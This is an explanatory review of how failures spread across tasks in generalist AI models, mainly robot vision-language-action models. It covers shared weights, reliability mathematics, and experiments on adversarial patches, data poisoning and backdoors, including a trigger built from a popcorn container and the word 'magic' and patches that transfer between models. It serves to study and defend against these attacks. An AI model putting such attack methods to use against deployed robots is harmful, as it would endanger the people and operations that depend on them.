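# Correlated Failure and Shared Vulnerabilities Across Tasks in Single-Weight Generalist Models

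## How one set of weights performs many tasks

A single-weight generalist is one trained neural network that performs many tasks, and a prompt or instruction tells it which one to perform. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. When training ends, the developers save the weights as a fixed set called a checkpoint, which the model then uses for every task. Chatbots work this way, and so do a growing number of robots. Previously, machine learning developers usually trained a separate model for each task.

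Engineers who build a system out of separate parts usually want fault isolation, so that a fault in one part does not make the others fail. A generalist model appears to have no such parts. One bad batch of training data, or one image designed to confuse the network, could in principle harm its performance on every task. Failures would then be correlated, meaning that tasks would fail together more often than if they failed independently. How far this happens is an empirical question, and the experiments are hard to interpret without some idea of how these models work internally.

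### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

The best-known early example is DeepMind's Gato, a network of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022, *A Generalist Agent*). With one set of weights, it played Atari games, captioned pictures, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato turned all its data into tokens, the integer codes that language models use for text. Word fragments were numbered from 0 to 31,999. Joint torques and other continuous readings were divided into 1,024 steps and given the next 1,024 codes. Images were split into rows of small squares. Button presses were integers below 1,024, so a button press and a word fragment could have the same number, and Gato could distinguish them only from the surrounding sequence. Like a language model, Gato then predicted the next token, which the software converted back into a word or a movement.

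Many of the tasks used the same robot body and the same kind of image, so the network needed some indication of which task to perform. Reed and colleagues gave it no task number and relied on the prompt alone to identify the task. A quarter of the training sequences began with part of another episode of the same task, and at test time the prompt was the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

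Gato, a generalist model from 2022, reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. In the simulated control tasks, the experts were specialist agents whose recorded play Gato had learned to imitate. The specialists outperformed Gato on Atari.

### One camera frame through OpenVLA

Researchers applied the idea to robotics with the vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Kim and colleagues (2024) released *OpenVLA*, a VLA with seven billion parameters that anyone can download. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers had tried most attacks on VLAs only on OpenVLA, and only in simulation.

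Suppose the instruction is "put eggplant into pot". A camera facing the robot takes one picture, which enters the model at 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, each convert it into 256 lists of numbers, one list for each small square of the image. SigLIP contributes more about what the objects are, DINOv2 more about where things lie. OpenVLA joins the two lists for each square end to end, and a small network, the projector, converts the result into the format that a language model uses for words. (The projector has two layers according to Kim and colleagues and three according to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a later paper on the same model.)

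The converted squares and the words of the instruction then enter Llama 2, an ordinary language model, as a single sequence. Llama 2 would normally continue with text, but Kim and colleagues overwrote the 256 least-used entries in its vocabulary with action codes and trained it to respond with seven of these codes: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. Each code stands for one of 256 equal slices of the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training movements. If that range were two centimetres along some axis, each slice would be about 0.08 millimetres wide. The arm moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. OpenVLA keeps no memory between cycles; *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) gives its history length as one frame.

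In symbols, with v for the picture, ℓ for the instruction, u₁ to u₇ for the action codes and θ for all the weights, the model computes

P(u₁, …, u₇ | v, ℓ) = p_θ(u₁ | v, ℓ) × p_θ(u₂ | v, ℓ, u₁) × … × p_θ(u₇ | v, ℓ, u₁, …, u₆).

The weights θ have no task label. If the user types "lift eggplant" instead, ℓ changes, and v changes too once the arm starts to move differently. Both encoders, the projector, Llama 2 and the 256 action codes stay the same for every task.

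Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that a model's skills depend on its encoders as well as the layers near its output. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, and they tried several versions of it on new tasks for a table-mounted arm. Retraining all the weights gave 69.7 percent success, retraining everything except the vision encoder gave 47.0 percent, and retraining only the last layer and the table of token codes gave 30.3 percent. The gaps between these results are wider than the margins of error, which are six to eight points with 33 trials per method. Another method, which trains small additions to every layer (1.4 percent of the parameters in all), did about as well as full retraining. These results suggest that the model needed changes in the parts all its old skills use to learn the new tasks well.

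People share weights across tasks because doing so has large benefits. Kim and colleagues trained OpenVLA on 970,000 demonstrations that many groups had recorded on many robots. When they trained a version on only one of those datasets, average success on eight tasks with that dataset's own robot fell from 76.3 to 45.6 percent. The full model had learned things from other robots and other tasks that helped it on these eight. Harmful lessons can probably transfer in the same way.

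The original version of that dataset contained a "do not move" action at the first step of every demonstration. Models trained on it kept predicting that action and froze mid-task. Deleting that step from the data fixed most cases. RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters whose developers had not cleaned the data, often froze too. A single recording defect had disabled robots across many tasks. Because the defect was in every demonstration, the freezing does not show whether a defect in one task's data would affect a task whose data was clean.

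### Generalists in use in late 2026

Newer systems keep the basic arrangement and have mostly closed the gap with specialist models. Physical Intelligence, which builds models for robots, reports in *π0.7* (2026) that one model folds laundry, makes espresso and builds boxes as well as the separate models the company had earlier tuned for each job. Besides an instruction, the model's prompt can include a desired speed, a quality level and a picture of how the scene should look when the step is done. Skills also transfer between robots. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80 percent success, although the company had collected no folding data on that robot.

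The *Gemini Robotics* product page describes Google DeepMind's family of robot models as an intelligence layer for any kind of robot. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the November version as the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, it pairs a model that plans from instructions and video with one that generates the movements. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, and humanoid robots running it assembled car components at several Mercedes-Benz factories with 96 percent success. Only partner companies have access so far.

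Infobae's *Amazon presentó FAR-1, una IA para robots* (2026) reports that Amazon has put FAR-1, a 62-billion-parameter model, into about 500 of its robots and plans to have it in about 5,000 in 2027. The company has not said which tasks those robots do. This is a small trial for a fleet that numbered a million robots in 2025, but one model in 5,000 robots would be a sizeable common point of failure.

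General language models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are the more familiar case. They write code, translate and summarise on request, without a separate model for each task. *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026) describes a model that anyone can download, fine-tune and build into a product. Ergo is a mixture of experts, which means that each token passes through only some of the weights, in this case 55 billion of 1.1 trillion. FAR-1 has a similar design. These models select weights for each token, which does not by itself give a task its own parameters, but two tasks in such a model may share fewer weights than two tasks in OpenVLA.

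### The LIBERO benchmark

Most robot experiments on shared failure take place in a simulator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built *LIBERO*, a benchmark of 130 tasks, originally to study how a robot learns one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. A task counts as done when certain conditions hold, such as a bowl being in a drawer.

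Later robot papers generally use four suites of ten tasks:

- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and the instruction picks one by its position.
- LIBERO-Object asks the robot to pick up and place a different object each time.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and the layout fixed and changes only what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long, or LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with mixed demands. It is a slice of a larger suite of 100.

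An attack that ruins all ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks is weaker evidence that failure spreads across tasks than it may seem, because all ten are variations on moving a bowl to a plate. LIBERO-Goal is a better test because every task starts from the same scene and only the instruction determines the behaviour. No two tasks in any of the four LIBERO suites differ nearly as much as folding a shirt and making espresso.

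### Patches, poisoned data and backdoors

Three kinds of attack come up again and again, and they differ in when they act and what they change.

An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted image designed to make a model fail whenever the patch is in view. Li and colleagues write an adversarial input as x + δ, where x is the normal input and δ is a disturbance. With a patch, the disturbance fills one region of the picture. The patch does not change the weights θ, so it has no effect on the model once it is removed.

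Poisoned data is training examples that someone has inserted or altered to make the trained model misbehave. If a training set has N clean examples and M poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is M/(N + M). Training on the mixture produces different weights than training on the clean examples alone, and the harm remains in those weights after the poisoned examples are removed from the training set.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears only when a trigger is present, which can be an object, an image pattern or a phrase. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data, and every backdoor attack on VLAs that Li and colleagues knew of used this method. In their own attack, the trigger was a popcorn container on the table together with the word "magic" in the instruction. They trained the model to take both the correct action on clean examples and the attacker's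 chosen action on triggered ones, so that ordinary testing would find little wrong.

| | When the attacker acts | What changes | When the model misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | After training, while the robot works | The camera picture | While the patch is in view |
| Poisoned data | Before or during training | The training set, and through it the weights | Whenever the damaged behaviour comes up |
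| Backdoor | Before or during training | The weights | When the trigger appears |

The placement of poisoned examples matters as much as their number. Li and colleagues poisoned 4 percent of the demonstrations, about two of the 50 in every task. If the backdoor then works on all ten tasks, this doesn't show that it spread, because every task had poisoned examples. To show spread, an experimenter has to poison some tasks and test others.

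The clean success rate is the share of tasks that a model completes with no trigger or patch present. The attack success rate measures how reliably an attack produces its effect, but studies define it differently. For attacks that only make the task fail, Li and colleagues define it as one minus the task success rate. In Kim and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed 46 percent of the LIBERO-Long trials without any attack, so an attack that had no effect would score 46 percent under this formula.

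### Three degrees of sharing

"Shared weights" can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement over the evidence comes down to which one a study tested.

Tasks may run on the *same checkpoint*, as laundry and espresso do in π0.7. The weights are identical, down to the last digit.

Different tasks may run on separate models that developers fine-tuned from one pretrained model, their *common ancestor*. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA separately for each of the four LIBERO suites, so their results come from four models on ten tasks each, not one model on forty. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune one of the company's models on their own data and run the result on hosted servers. One customer makes a two-armed robot that smooths the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. The company has long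 argued that a generalist should be a foundation for specialised models, fine-tuned with modest amounts of new data. A flaw in the foundation may pass to each customer's model, or fine-tuning may remove it. Shared ancestry can also predate the robot training. OpenVLA is built from SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2, whose training data is not public, so its users cannot check what else it inherited.

The models may instead be *separately built*, each trained independently from the start. Kim and colleagues trained Diffusion Policy, a method for learning from demonstrations, from scratch on each LIBERO suite. Its average success rate was 72.4 percent, against OpenVLA's 76.5, and it beat OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object, so building separately sacrificed little performance on these narrow tasks. Separately built models can still share errors. Diffusion Policy and OpenVLA learned each suite from the same demonstrations,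 so a bad demonstration could have misled both. Gato shares no weights with the specialists it imitated, yet it could have copied their mistakes.

For fault isolation, a service is a bounded AI component built for one kind of task, which its owner can test, replace or switch off independently. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed getting broad capability from many such services. From the outside, a generalist model can look like such a collection, with a laundry prompt seeming to call one service and an espresso prompt another. This resemblance doesn't show whether the apparent services fail separately.

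The architecture alone doesn't determine whether two tasks fail together. Both prompts reach the same weights, so nothing guarantees separate failure, but training may have put the two skills in largely different parts of the network. Kim and colleagues' results suggest how uneven the effects of a change can be. When they cut OpenVLA's training data down to one dataset, success at putting an eggplant into a pot fell from ten trials in ten to two. On a task that tested whether the robot picked the object named in the instruction, the score went from 7.5 to 8. Ten trials per task is very few, and training on less data is different from damaging the network. Still, the same change to the same network lowered performance on only one of the two tasks. If two tasks failed independently, the chance of both failing would be the product of their separate chances of failure. We want to know how far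 above that product the chance of both failing is in real systems.

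## Mathematical models of joint failure

Suppose a company runs ten tasks on ten separate services, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of compromising each service. The chance that at least one task fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Now suppose that one shared model runs all ten tasks, and that compromising it makes every task fail. If the attacker again has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one task fails and the chance that all ten fail are both 1 percent.

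The expected number of failed tasks is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 either way. Sharing changes how failures cluster, not their average number.

Most real arrangements lie in between. For example, ten services might share an ancestor, and half of each service's 1 percent risk might come from a flaw in that ancestor that brings down all ten.

| | Ten independent services | Ten services, half the risk in common | One shared model |
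|---|---|---|---|
| At least one task fails | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| All ten tasks fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected number of failed tasks | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even a common cause with a probability of one in a million would make all ten services 10¹⁴ times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. The claim that they will never all fail together therefore depends almost entirely on their having no common cause of failure.

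The better arrangement depends on how much harm different failures do. An assembly line that needs all ten tasks has a 9.6 percent chance of stopping if it uses separate services and a 1 percent chance if it uses a shared model. A hospital that can manage for a day without any one task, but not without all ten at once, is better off with separate services.

The example assumes that separate services fail independently, that compromising the shared model ruins every task, and that the shared model is as likely to be compromised as each separate service. The shared model could be less likely to be compromised, because a company can spend its whole security budget on it, or more likely, because an attacker gains more by breaking into it. Researchers have studied the other two assumptions mathematically, and both are usually too simple.

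### Why separately written programs fail together

In the 1970s and 1980s, software engineers hoped to make critical programs, such as flight controls, more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on each output. If the programs failed independently, a few mediocre ones would make a highly reliable system. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the programs generally won't fail independently, even if the teams never communicate.

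Their argument starts from the fact that some inputs are harder than others. Let d(x), the difficulty of input x, be the share of all the programs teams might have written that fail on x. A random program fails on a random input with probability E[d], the average difficulty of the inputs that the system meets in use. Now take two programs from teams that worked independently. On a particular input x, each fails with probability d(x), so both fail with probability d(x)². Averaged over inputs, the probability that both fail is

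E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

This equation rearranges the definition of variance. The first term on the right is the answer we would get by assuming independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two programs each have a failure probability of 0.001 on 99 percent of inputs and 0.5 on the other 1 percent. The average is 0.00599, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0036 percent of inputs. The actual figure is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25 percent, which is about 70 times as high. It is higher because when the first program fails, there is an 83 percent chance that the input is a hard one, so the second program also fails in 42 percent of these cases. A second program is still worth having if either one can do the job, because it cuts failures from 0.6 percent to 0.25 percent, but the benefit is far smaller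 than it would be if failures were independent.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99 percent of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs lowers the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if the programs failed independently, it would lower it more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Adding programs can also raise the failure rate, because on inputs that most programs get wrong, each additional voter makes a wrong majority more likely. In another of their examples, the failure rate is lowest with seven programs.

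The model assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, but attackers choose their inputs. An attacker who can find the hard inputs in the example above makes both programs fail a quarter of the time, 100 times as often as random inputs would, so the hardest inputs matter more for security than the average.

The formula also assumes that each program is an independent draw from one population. If one team copies from another, their programs fail together more often than the formula predicts. A mistake in the specification given to every team raises d(x) for all of them, but the formula still holds. Training two robot models on the same bad demonstrations, as could have happened with OpenVLA and Diffusion Policy, probably has a similar effect.

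Finally, the result is an average over programs, so two particular programs may have no failing inputs in common. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that nobody can estimate d(x) for a new project, because this would take a large number of independently written programs. Experimenters can still test whether programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs and found that their failures were not independent.

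### Deliberately different methods

Separate builders can in theory do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, and for methods A and B the probability that both programs fail is

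E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. If the hard 1 percent of inputs in the earlier example is a different 1 percent for each method, and the other numbers stay the same, the programs fail together on about 0.0011 percent of inputs, less than a third of the estimate that assumes independence.

It would be unwise to count on negatively correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues mention one dataset with a negative correlation, from an experiment in which researchers had planted the errors, and they call that case rather contrived. Using different methods can also make joint failure more likely. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a pair with one of each may fail together more often than two A programs would. When two of three programs have to be right, three different methods can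 do worse than one method used three times, even if all the methods are equally reliable on average. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which testing and debugging make each program more reliable but may make the programs more alike.

These models are about several programs that do the same task, but the mathematics also fits different tasks if x stands for the circumstances they have in common, such as a dim room or a patch on the wall. Let F_i be 1 if task i fails and 0 if it succeeds. A standard identity, the law of total covariance, gives

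Cov(F_i, F_j) = E[Cov(F_i, F_j | x)] + Cov(d_i(x), d_j(x)).

The first term on the right reflects luck in building the model, since developers might have ended up with a better or worse one in the same circumstances. This term is zero if the two tasks run on separately built models, because luck with one is independent of luck with the other. If both tasks run on the same checkpoint, one unlucky set of weights may be bad at both. The second term reflects circumstances that are hard for both tasks, such as a dim room, and remains even when the models are built separately.

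How large the first term is for a single-weight generalist depends on how damage gets from one task to another inside the network.

### How training on one task changes another

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and each training update moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

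θ′ = θ − η ∇L_i(θ).

Here i is the task that the training examples come from, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the effect on another task j by treating its loss as a straight slope over this short distance:

L_j(θ′) − L_j(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_i · ∇L_j.

The dot product on the right multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular.

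In a hypothetical model with two weights and a learning rate of 0.01, an attacker poisons task i with a batch whose gradient is (3, 0). If another task's gradient is (−2, 1), its dot product with the poisoned gradient is −6, so the update raises that task's loss by 0.06 and the damage spreads. If the other gradient is (2, 1), the loss falls by 0.06, so the poisoned update helps that task. A task with the gradient (0, 1) is sensitive only to the second weight, which the update doesn't change, so the damage doesn't spread to it.

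The dot product of two tasks' gradients is a sum over all the network's layers and their parts, so harm through one part can cancel help through another. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) splits the sum into blocks of parameters and shows that an update for one task has no first-order effect on another if the two use entirely separate blocks. Even without separate blocks, two random directions among OpenVLA's seven billion weights would be almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. The gradients of two robot tasks aren't random, though, because the tasks share encoders and often need similar movements. *Gradient Coordination for Quantifying and Maximizing Knowledge Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) reports that the cosine between tasks' gradients tended to rise early in training, so the alignment isn't fixed.

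The formula also applies to backdoors. If an attacker trains the model on triggered examples from task i, the backdoor will start to appear in task j when the same update makes the attacker's chosen action more likely on triggered examples from task j. This depends on how well the attacker's goals in the two tasks align, not on ordinary performance on task j. A backdoor could therefore spread to many tasks without visibly harming ordinary performance on them.

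All this holds for one small step. For larger changes, as *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) notes, a better approximation includes the curvature of the loss. The next term is

½ η² ∇L_iᵀ H_j ∇L_i,

where the matrix H_j, called the Hessian, describes how sharply task j's loss curves in each direction. For a skill that the model has already learned well, this may be the more important term. Such a skill sits near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where ∇L_j is close to zero, and so the first-order formula predicts almost no effect from any update. But a long enough walk away from the bottom leads uphill unless the valley happens to be flat in that direction. Ten equal steps in a straight line multiply the first-order term by ten and the curvature term by a hundred. A little poisoned fine-tuning might thus leave the old skills intact, and a lot of it might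 ruin them.

In practice, many training methods rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which changes the dot product in the formula. Loss is also an imperfect guide to a robot's success, because equal increases in loss can have very different consequences. A gripper a few millimetres off may still pick up a shirt but miss the handle of a cup.

### One disturbed image against many tasks

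An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to alter what the camera sees. The relevant gradient is then that of the loss with respect to the image. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proved that an attack becomes harder as the attacker tries to disrupt more tasks with a single perturbation, which seems to favour generalists.

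They considered a network with one shared encoder and a separate output network for each of M tasks. The attacker adds a disturbance δ of limited size to the image and tries to raise the average loss over all the tasks. If δ is tiny, the most that it can raise the average loss is the size of δ times the length of the average gradient. When the tasks' gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average gets shorter in proportion to 1/√M. Ten tasks are then about a third as vulnerable as one by this measure, and 100 tasks a tenth as vulnerable. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, the theorem makes vulnerability proportional to

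√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, ten tasks have 61 percent of the vulnerability of one, and adding more tasks cannot reduce this below 55 percent. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, adding more does not reduce vulnerability.

For M uncorrelated tasks, the average loss per task falls as 1/√M, but the total damage is M times the average and so grows as √M. An attacker who faces ten tasks does about three times as much total damage as one who faces a single task, though less damage to each task.

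The proof also does not depend on shared weights. Ten separate networks that take the same image as input have ten gradients, which cancel in the same way. Sharing weights affects the result only by changing the sizes of the gradients and the correlations between them, and it probably raises the correlations. The theorem therefore gives very little support for using one generalist instead of ten separate networks.

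It also makes assumptions that may fail in practice. The disturbance must be small enough for the linear approximation to hold, and a printed patch on a robot's table is usually too large. The gradients must average to zero and all be of similar size.

Mao and colleagues' theorem covers attacks on all tasks at once, but they also tested attacks on one task at a time. They used networks trained on pairs of tasks from a set of 11 that included estimating depth in photographs of rooms. Training on a second task made the first one more robust in 90 of 110 pairings, and the average improvement was 10 percent. One of the larger gains was in segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Under attack, a network trained on segmentation alone scored 13.4 out of 100, and one that also learned depth scored 19.3. The first network scored 43.2 without an attack,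 so most of the damage remained. The comparison slightly favours the paired networks, because the researchers tried two settings for each pair and kept the more robust one.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 multi-task models and found the benefit unreliable. It held up when they limited the overall length of the disturbance, as the theorem does, but not reliably when they limited the change to each pixel, allowed stronger attacks, or used larger networks. With two larger encoders, ResNet50 and ResNet152, 80 percent of the multi-task models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task. The type of limit can't fully explain the disagreement, since Mao and colleagues also limited the change per pixel in their experiments. However, their limit for the 110 pairings was half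 the one Ghamizi and colleagues normally used, which may explain some of it.

Unequal gradients probably explain part of this. Suppose one task has a gradient of length 1, and we add an unrelated task whose gradient has length 10. The average of the two has length ½√(1² + 10²), or about 5, so adding the task makes the average loss about five times as vulnerable. Ghamizi and colleagues proved that, with equally weighted tasks, the increase in vulnerability from adding one is at most proportional to the typical length of its gradient plus that of the most vulnerable existing task. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the bound. An upper bound can't prove that vulnerability rises, but in their experiments it often did, mainly when segmentation was added to the tasks under attack. Mao and colleagues had noticed a similar exception with depth, which they attributed to its large range of output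 values.

In a network trained on segmentation and depth estimation, a standard attack on segmentation raised segmentation error by 86 percent when the tasks had equal weight in training and by 52 percent when vulnerable tasks had less weight. A stronger attack that adapts its step size raised the error by 92 percent even with the adjusted weights. Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that the only dependable way to gain robustness was to add tasks that are hard to attack.

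In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied how much of the network the tasks shared, which neither study above did. They used three tasks on pictures of rooms: segmentation, depth and surface normals (the directions that surfaces face). Their setups ranged from three entirely separate networks to a single encoder that all three tasks used. They attacked one task and measured the damage to the other two as a fraction of the damage to the target.

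| Task under attack | Separate networks | Fully shared encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Sharing weights clearly spread more of the damage to the other tasks, but even with a fully shared encoder, those tasks suffered on average at most about half as much as the target. Separate networks didn't fully isolate the tasks, because an image designed to fool one network can also fool another that shares no weights with it. These attacks targeted only one task, but when Zhang and colleagues balanced the attack across all the tasks, it did more overall damage than the simpler attacks did on most of their networks.

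The table covers only a few networks, and the separate ones had three times as many parameters in total as the fully shared one, so some of the difference may be due to size. Results on a second dataset, with five tasks, were less regular. There, going from separate networks to a fully shared encoder more than tripled the average damage from attacks on surface normals, but slightly reduced the damage from attacks on segmentation and depth.

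## Experiments with adversarial patches

If an adversarial patch designed against one set of tasks also works against others, anyone who can put a picture on a robot's table can cause correlated failure. Mao and colleagues' theorem gives little reassurance because it covers only tiny perturbations.

OpenVLA's design suggests how the damage could spread. Its vision encoders divide the camera picture into a 16-by-16 grid of squares. A patch covering 5 percent of the picture, a common size in these experiments, touches between 16 and 25 squares. The encoders calculate the numbers for each square partly from the other squares, so the patch can also change the numbers for a cup on the far side of the table. Every later stage works from these numbers because the model has no other visual input. The encoders don't receive the instruction, so the same picture with the same patch produces the same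 altered numbers for every task.

Altered numbers don't necessarily cause failure. A robot putting a bowl on a plate may still succeed if the patch mostly changed numbers that don't matter for this task.

### Four OpenVLA models and one patch

In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first tests of adversarial patches on VLAs. They designed patches using the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long, then tried them on that model and on the three OpenVLA models fine-tuned for the other LIBERO suites. They ran 500 trials per suite and never placed the patch over the robot or an object. The table gives failure rates in percent.

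| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 |
| Patch of random noise | 28.8 | 14.8 | 21.0 | 48.4 |
| Patch designed to cause the largest movement errors | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patch designed to turn the gripper off course | 96.2 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 96.8 |
| Patch designed to suppress one rotation of the gripper | 94.0 | 37.4 | 51.2 | 87.6 |

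With the strongest patch in view, the robot failed all 2,000 trials, including 1,500 on tasks that were not used to design the patch. Random noise did little harm outside LIBERO-Spatial, so the patch's content mattered.

The last row shows that a patch can disturb every task's movements in the same way but make only some tasks fail. The patch that suppressed one rotation caused far fewer failures on LIBERO-Object than on LIBERO-Spatial, and Wang and colleagues point out that many tasks hardly need that rotation.

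All ten tasks in each suite ran on the same checkpoint. The checkpoints for different suites had only their base model in common, and fine-tuning them on different demonstrations did not remove the shared weakness.

Wang and colleagues also designed patches from photographs of real robots, using the original OpenVLA model, and the strongest of these again caused 100 percent failure in the simulator. When Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the same type of patch in *VLA-Hijack*, their OpenVLA models failed only 28 to 49 percent of trials, compared with 25 to 49 percent with random noise. The two groups may have optimised their patches for different lengths of time, but transfer from real photographs to simulated tasks still looks less dependable than transfer between simulated tasks.

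### Why a patch might work on another model

An attacker often can't access the model a robot uses and has to design the patch on a different one. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a reason this should work. They gave two robot models the same images and compared their visual features, which are the outputs of the encoders and the projector. A linear map from the first model's features accounted for about 65 percent of the variance in the second's.

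Let z(x) be the first model's features for picture x, and g(x) the second's. Lu and colleagues assume that

g(x) = z(x)A + e(x),

where A is the linear map and e is whatever the map misses. A patch that changes z by Δz then changes g by Δz A + Δe. If Δe is never longer than ε, it follows that

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min(A) ‖Δz‖ − ε.

Here σ_min(A), the smallest singular value of A, is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. If the patch moves the first model's features by 10 units, σ_min(A) is 0.5 and ε is 2, the second model's features must move by at least 3 units. If σ_min(A) is 0.1 instead, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing because a distance is always at least zero.

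The guarantee is probably vacuous for real models. Lu and colleagues found that the two sets of features matched closely in a small number of directions, and if the map shrinks the other directions to almost nothing, σ_min(A) is close to zero. The map also missed about a third of the variance, and it might miss more when a picture contains a patch unlike anything in the training data. Even a large change in the features might not make the robot fail. Still, the argument makes it plausible that a patch can transfer if it moves the features in directions the two models share.

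Lu and colleagues designed a patch using OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long and tested it on other models. All but one were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the faster and more accurate successor to OpenVLA introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*. The exception was π0, an early Physical Intelligence model with a different backbone and training data.

| Model under attack | Success without patch | Success with patch |
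|---|---|---|
| One OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| Four OpenVLA-OFT models, one for each suite | 97% | 43.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% |

The first row is strong evidence about a single checkpoint. One set of weights performed all forty tasks, and a patch from a different model reduced success to 10 percent or less on every suite. Lu and colleagues did not include a random patch in this comparison, but one of the older patches they tried left the same model with 69 percent success, so the presence of a patch alone probably explains less than a third of the drop.

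The jointly trained model also did worse than the four separate ones on the same forty tasks. Lu and colleagues tried seven kinds of patch, each made once from simulated images and once from real ones, and the joint model had the lower average success against 13 of the 14 patches. On LIBERO-Long, however, the separate model usually did worse against patches made from simulated images, perhaps because those patches came from a model fine-tuned on the same suite. The results suggest that using separate checkpoints provides some isolation even when they derive from the same model, although the comparison included only one joint model, so the difference could have another cause.

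Larger patches generally reduced success more. With patches made from real images, the four separate models' average success fell from 80 percent when the patch covered 3 percent of the picture to 21 percent when it covered 10 percent. The trend was less regular within individual suites. On LIBERO-Object, for example, success was 74 percent with a 5 percent patch, 78 percent with a 7 percent patch and 6 percent with a 10 percent patch.

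### A robot's picture of its own arm

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although they hadn't designed them to. Fu and colleagues propose an explanation. A model has to locate the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so if it mistakes the patch for the arm, it plans from the wrong starting point.

They designed a patch to exploit this on the OpenVLA model for LIBERO-Spatial and tested it on 12 models, four from each of three families. The other three OpenVLA models failed nearly every trial. The UniVLA models, which represent actions differently, failed 88 percent of trials on LIBERO-Spatial, 100 percent on Object, 25 percent on Goal and 81 percent on Long. The CronusVLA models, which use several camera frames at a time, failed only 12 to 28 percent of trials, compared with 4 to 14 percent without a patch.

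An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the failure rate of the LIBERO-Spatial OpenVLA model from 16 to 66 percent, which supports the explanation for that model. The same picture never raised a UniVLA model's failure rate above 16 percent. If all VLAs shared a weakness in finding the arm, CronusVLA should also have failed much more often than it did.

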